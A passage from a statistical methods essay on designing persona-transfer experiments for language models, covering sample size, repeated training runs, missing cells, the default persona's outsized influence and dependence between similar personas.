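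The source–recipient correlation is just as hard to estimate precisely. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate from 15 personas has a standard error of at least 0.27, so a value of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Mutual transfer is easier to estimate because 15 personas form 105 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.1.

### What the published power studies cover

Psychologists have studied sample size for round robins, but mostly for many small groups of people, whereas a persona study usually has one group, the whole grid. Lashley and Kenny (1998) discuss sample size at length in *Power estimation in social relations analyses*. Kenny's website also describes AID_SRM, a program the two wrote to help researchers choose the design, the number of groups and the number of people in each.

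Bhangale and Jorgensen (2025) provide the most useful recent evidence in *Empirical Bayes Priors for MCMC Estimation of the Multivariate Social Relations Model*. They simulated 10 or 25 groups of 6, 8, 10 or 20 people, 1,000 times for each combination. With the software's default priors, Bayesian estimates of the source and recipient parameters could be badly biased in groups of six or eight. Ten groups of ten gave less bias than 25 groups of six, even though they had 100 people in total rather than 150. Each person in a larger group has more partners, which provides more information about that person.

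Even when Bhangale and Jorgensen centred every prior on the true value, which researchers couldn't do with real data, estimates for people stayed biased in small samples unless the priors were also narrow. Maximum likelihood estimates were nearly unbiased but unstable. With ten groups of six, 98 of the 1,000 samples produced a correlation outside the possible range, including one of −53. That design has 60 people, and a grid of 15 personas is smaller than any design they tried.

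Newsom (2019), in *Sample Size Issues and Power*, says that in ordinary multilevel regression, having more groups generally matters more than having more cases per group. A "group" there is whatever has a random effect, which in a transfer grid is a persona, and the cases are its cells. Newsom's advice is therefore to add personas, which doesn't conflict with Bhangale and Jorgensen's result, since that result is a reason to put them all in one grid.

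A large round robin is exhausting for people, but 60 personas can all go into one grid. The researcher needs 60 training runs however the personas are grouped. With the example's variances, one grid of 60 gives a relative standard error of 19% for the source variance, while ten grids of six give 25%. The single grid needs 3,540 off-diagonal tests instead of 300, which is worthwhile when each test takes little compute.

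### Thirty training runs

Suppose a training run costs $100, testing one trained copy under one persona costs $1, and a researcher can afford 30 runs. The next table uses the example's variances, except that 0.10 of the source variance and 0.10 of the pairwise variance now come from chance differences between training runs. This leaves a true source variance of 0.30.

| Design | Average estimate of the source variance | Standard error | Standard error of the gap between two named sources | Chance of ordering two random sources correctly |
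|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 personas, 1 run each | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 83% |
| 15 personas, 2 runs each | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 87% |
| 10 personas, 3 runs each | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 89% |
| 6 personas, 5 runs each | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 91% |

The last two columns treat the recipients as fixed. Thirty personas with one run each give the most precise estimate, but it is not an estimate of the intended quantity because it includes chance differences between training runs. Among the designs that can remove those differences, more personas are better for estimating the variance, and more runs per persona are better for ranking particular sources.

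A compromise is to train 24 personas once and repeat six of them, which lowers the standard error for the source variance to about 0.14. This is risky because six repeats give a poor estimate of the run variance. If the run variance were 0.40, which is conceivable for reinforcement learning, the standard error would be about 0.29, compared with 0.21 for 15 personas with two runs each. Two runs per persona is the safer default when the run variance is unknown.

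For ranking, the gain from each additional run shrinks quickly. *Power Contours*, a paper on sample sizes in psychology and neuroscience, points to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how the reliability of a test rises as it gains items. With runs in place of items:

reliability with R runs = R × reliability with one run / [1 + (R − 1) × reliability with one run]

Reliability here is the share of the variance among estimated source effects that isn't due to chance differences between training runs. It is 0.75 with one run per persona (0.30 out of 0.40), 0.86 with two and 0.90 with three. A developer with eight personas to compare would do well to train two or three times under each, and has no reason to train under any others.

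Sometimes the choice between more personas and more repeats hardly affects statistical power. *Power Contours* describes simulations in which every participant has a true effect in the same direction and the variance grows with the mean. In these simulations, power stays almost constant when a researcher uses fewer participants and more trials for each. The same might be true of a test of whether average transfer is above zero, if the habit spreads at least slightly to every persona, but the paper says that strong evidence about when the condition holds is lacking.

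### Grids with missing parts

Recipients need no training, so the cheapest way to enlarge a grid is to add recipient columns. In the design with 15 personas and two runs each, testing the 30 trained copies under 60 personas would cost $1,800 and reduce the relative standard error for a dominant recipient variance from 38% to 18%. Training two copies under each of the other 45 personas would cost $9,000. The extra columns barely improve the estimate of source variance. They don't improve the estimates of source–recipient covariance or mutual transfer, which depend only on the 15 personas used as both sources and recipients. Liu and colleagues' grids also have more recipients than sources.

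If the two sets don't overlap, neither of those covariances can be estimated. Kenny's block design avoids this while leaving out about half of the tests. It splits one group in two, and each member interacts with everyone in the other half, as when four men each talk with four women. For personas, that means training under all of them and testing each trained copy only on the other half. Every persona is then both a source and a recipient, and every tested pair is tested in both directions. But if the halves are villains and professionals, the design doesn't measure spread among villains, and a villain's source effect describes only its influence on professionals. The design reduces testing but not training, so it rarely suits a persona study.

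Other gaps are accidental, such as cells lost because a model's answers were incoherent. Including variables that account for why data are missing can reduce the resulting bias, as Jorgensen, Bhangale and Rosseel (2024) note in *Two-Stage Limited-Information Estimation for Structural Equation Models of Round-Robin Variables*. If strange personas lose more cells, the statistical model should include a measure of strangeness.

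Guo and colleagues instead run their permutation test on blocks of cells with no gaps, and prove it valid as long as the errors remain exchangeable given the pattern of missing cells. In a transfer grid, each block leaves out most of the cells, because the diagonal is unusable too and a complete block must therefore take its rows and columns from different personas. With 15 personas, the largest possible block has 7 × 8 = 56 of the 210 cells.

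### A fixed list or a sample?

All these standard errors for variances treat the personas as random draws from a population. Researchers almost always write a list instead, usually aiming for variety. Zhao and colleagues' list, for example, ranges from a counsellor to a string of random text. Generalising from such a list to personas in general therefore assumes that it behaves like a random sample of them.

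A variance estimate can be badly wrong when this assumption fails. Suppose the personas a company might deploy have source effects spread evenly between −10 and 10 points, which gives a variance of 33. A researcher who prefers vivid characters, and picks only from near the two ends, will find a variance close to 100. Adding more vivid characters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. This is the best reason for treating the personas as a fixed list, in which case the source variance only summarises how much these personas differ.

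Treating the personas as fixed still requires assumptions. Guo and colleagues condition on the units they observe, but their test requires that, given the explanatory variables, shuffling rows and columns leaves the distribution of the errors unchanged. They show that this can fail even when the corresponding assumption about a population holds, for example when whatever determines the explanatory variable also drives the errors. They regard the fixed-unit and population approaches as complementary.

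However, few people read a paper about goblins and angels to learn only about those prompts. Developers and users will write new personas, and a fixed-list analysis supports no conclusions about those, no matter how many runs it includes. Exchangeability can also be a judgement rather than a fact about sampling. If a researcher has no reason, before seeing the scores, to expect the merchant to be a stronger source than the counsellor, it is reasonable to let each one's scores inform the estimate for the other, as shrinkage does. That judgement is harder to defend when the list includes both role descriptions and random text.

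Personas can be drawn at random from an existing list without much difficulty. Thirty roles drawn this way from Lu and colleagues' 275, for example, would support claims about the other 245, though not about every persona anyone could write. Sampling a large share of the list also makes the grid mean more precise, because the part of its variance that comes from source and recipient effects is multiplied by about 1 − n/N, where n is the number of personas drawn and N is the length of the list. Drawing 30 from 275 cuts the corresponding standard error by only 6%, but drawing 15 from 20 halves it.

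A study may have only three families of personas, such as villains, professionals and fantasy creatures, which is too few to estimate how much families vary. Jorgensen and colleagues prefer fixed effects when a study has few round-robin groups. Koster and colleagues suggest a separate indicator for each group, although this largely rules out using variables that describe whole groups. The same approach seems right for families, with a fixed term for each family and personas treated as random draws within it.

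### When one persona makes the variance

The default persona is the most likely exception to any claim about a population of personas. A model has only one default, post-training shapes it far more than any other character, and some evidence suggests that closeness to it affects how widely a habit spreads. The social relations model also assumes that the two members of a pair are not meaningfully different, or "indistinguishable" in Bhangale and Jorgensen's term. A pair made up of the default and a pirate persona arguably violates this assumption.

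One unusual persona can account for most of the source variance. If its source effect exceeds the average of the others by d, it adds d²/n to the variance of the n source effects. Suppose 14 personas have source effects with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a fifteenth, the default persona, is 20 points above their average. The variance across all 15 is then about 35, and the default persona contributes about 27 of that. A paper could therefore report large differences between sources even though 14 of its 15 personas are nearly alike.

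The variance also depends on the size of the grid. With 49 ordinary personas instead of 14, it would halve to about 17, even with no change to the default or the other personas. The variance therefore doesn't describe a population of personas.

The default persona can also create a correlation between source and recipient effects. Across 15 personas, the correlation is 0.58 if the default is 20 points above the others as a source and 10 points above them as a recipient, even when the other 14 personas' source and recipient effects are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 3.

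The most informative remedy is to give the default its own terms. Jorgensen and colleagues show how explanatory variables enter the model for each role:

source(i) = β × default(i) + remaining source effect(i)

recipient(j) = α × default(j) + remaining recipient effect(j)

Here default(i) is 1 for the default persona and 0 for the rest, so β and α measure how far the default differs from the others in each role. The source variance now describes only the other 14 personas, and falls from 35 to 9 in the example. The same fit shows whether the default is exceptional. The 20-point gap in the example is 6.4 times the standard error expected for a new persona drawn from the same population as the others (3 × √(1 + 1/14), or 3.1).

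Dropping the default's row and column gives much the same variance and is easier to explain, but it discards the persona that most users meet. It's probably best to report the variance both ways.

A further step is to treat the default persona as a separate role, as family researchers do with mothers, fathers and children, whose effects may have different averages and variances. Spread from the default, spread to the default and spread among the other personas would each have their own parameters. A study of a single base model has only one default, so it can't estimate how much defaults vary. A study of ten base models would have ten defaults, much as a family study has one father per family.

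None of this is enough if Zhao and colleagues are right about the mechanism. They propose that the default persona is shared across contexts and influences the model's behaviour under every other persona. Training under a persona close to the default would then change the shared part, and the change would appear under other personas even in a grid that doesn't include the default. The default's influence would extend beyond its own row and column, so a researcher should also use each persona's distance from the default to explain its source effect. Jorgensen and colleagues' equations allow this if distance replaces the 0 or 1.

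### Personas that resemble each other

A shared default is one way for two cells to be related without having a persona in common. Resemblance is another. *Story Imprinting* found that the Assistant takes up the habits of the characters it most resembles, even when the trigger comes in the first message of a conversation. Two similar pirates should therefore tend to pick up the same habits. For four different personas, the covariance between two cells is:

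covariance of cell(A, B) and cell(C, D) = cov[source(A), source(C)] + cov[source(A), recipient(D)] + cov[recipient(B), source(C)] + cov[recipient(B), recipient(D)]

The social relations model and dyadic cluster-robust standard errors both set all four terms to zero. Most pairs of cells in a grid of 15 personas have no persona in common, so even small covariances can add up. If the 15 personas form five families of three, and source effects and recipient effects each correlate at 0.5 within families, the standard error of the grid mean rises from 0.19 to 0.26. These effects then provide only as much information about the mean as those of 7.5 unrelated personas would.

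Econometricians have begun to work on this problem for places. *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* illustrates it with income growth in 3,055 US counties, after allowing for each county's response to national growth. The average correlation is 0.32 between counties less than 100 km apart and 0.02 between those at least 2,000 km apart. It is still 0.23 between nearby counties in different states. State labels therefore don't capture all of the dependence, and a researcher's labels for families of personas may not either.

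Jochmans (2026), in *Two-Way Clustering with Non-Exchangeable Data*, considers ordered units whose dependence fades as they get further apart. One remedy extends the usual variance formula for large grids, which sums the squared deviations of each unit's average score from the grid mean. Jochmans also adds products of deviations for units a few places apart, giving less weight to more distant ones. The other remedy is a bootstrap that draws runs of consecutive units instead of single units.

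Jochmans simulated 250 units and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true mean.

| Correlation between neighbours | Dependence ignored | Products of nearby units added | Bootstrap with blocks of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 74% | 91% | 94% |

The method is for undirected data, which have one score per pair. Jochmans sketches a directed version, in which the sum of each unit's source and recipient effects replaces that unit's average. Tang and colleagues' grid of teachers and students is the closest to an ordered persona grid, because its units are 13 snapshots of one model in the order of training. But 13 is far fewer than 250, and a block of any useful length would cover much of the sequence.

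*Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* extends the idea from a line to a map. Its jackknife removes a unit together with its neighbours, and needs a correction because it can otherwise count the noise in single pairs twice. When units have no effects of their own but still interact, the paper recalculates the estimate within small regions of the map to see how much it varies. A researcher who doesn't know which case applies can use the wider of the two resulting intervals. In data on commuting around Raleigh and Durham, North Carolina, a link between commuting and being in the same county was significant with conventional dyadic standard errors but not with the wider interval. According to the paper, this interval can be quite conservative in samples of realistic size.

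The theory covers complete undirected grids whose units occupy every point of a regular rectangular lattice. The paper notes that distance could instead mean similarity in technology or products, given suitable conditions on where units lie and how dependence fades. For personas, those conditions would be demanding:

- Every persona needs a position that the researcher measures separately from the transfer scores, for instance from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.
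- Dependence has to fade as that distance grows. A default that influences every persona would prevent this, unless the model accounts for it first.
- The map needs few dimensions. Internal activity has thousands, and in a space like that most personas may be about equally far apart, so that none has a clear neighbourhood.
- New personas have to extend the map instead of filling it in. A hundred variations on one pirate add many cells but little information about anything except pirates.
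- The pattern of dependence has to be the same all over the map, including near the default.

Nobody appears to have checked these conditions for personas, and even if the conditions held, 15 personas would be too few for the remedies. Treating each family as the unit and leaving out one family at a time is more realistic for a grid that small. Five families give four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, compared with 2.1 for 15 unrelated personas. Choosing 15 dissimilar personas would avoid much of the dependence, but they would be less representative of the personas developers deploy, which tend to be variations on a helpful assistant.
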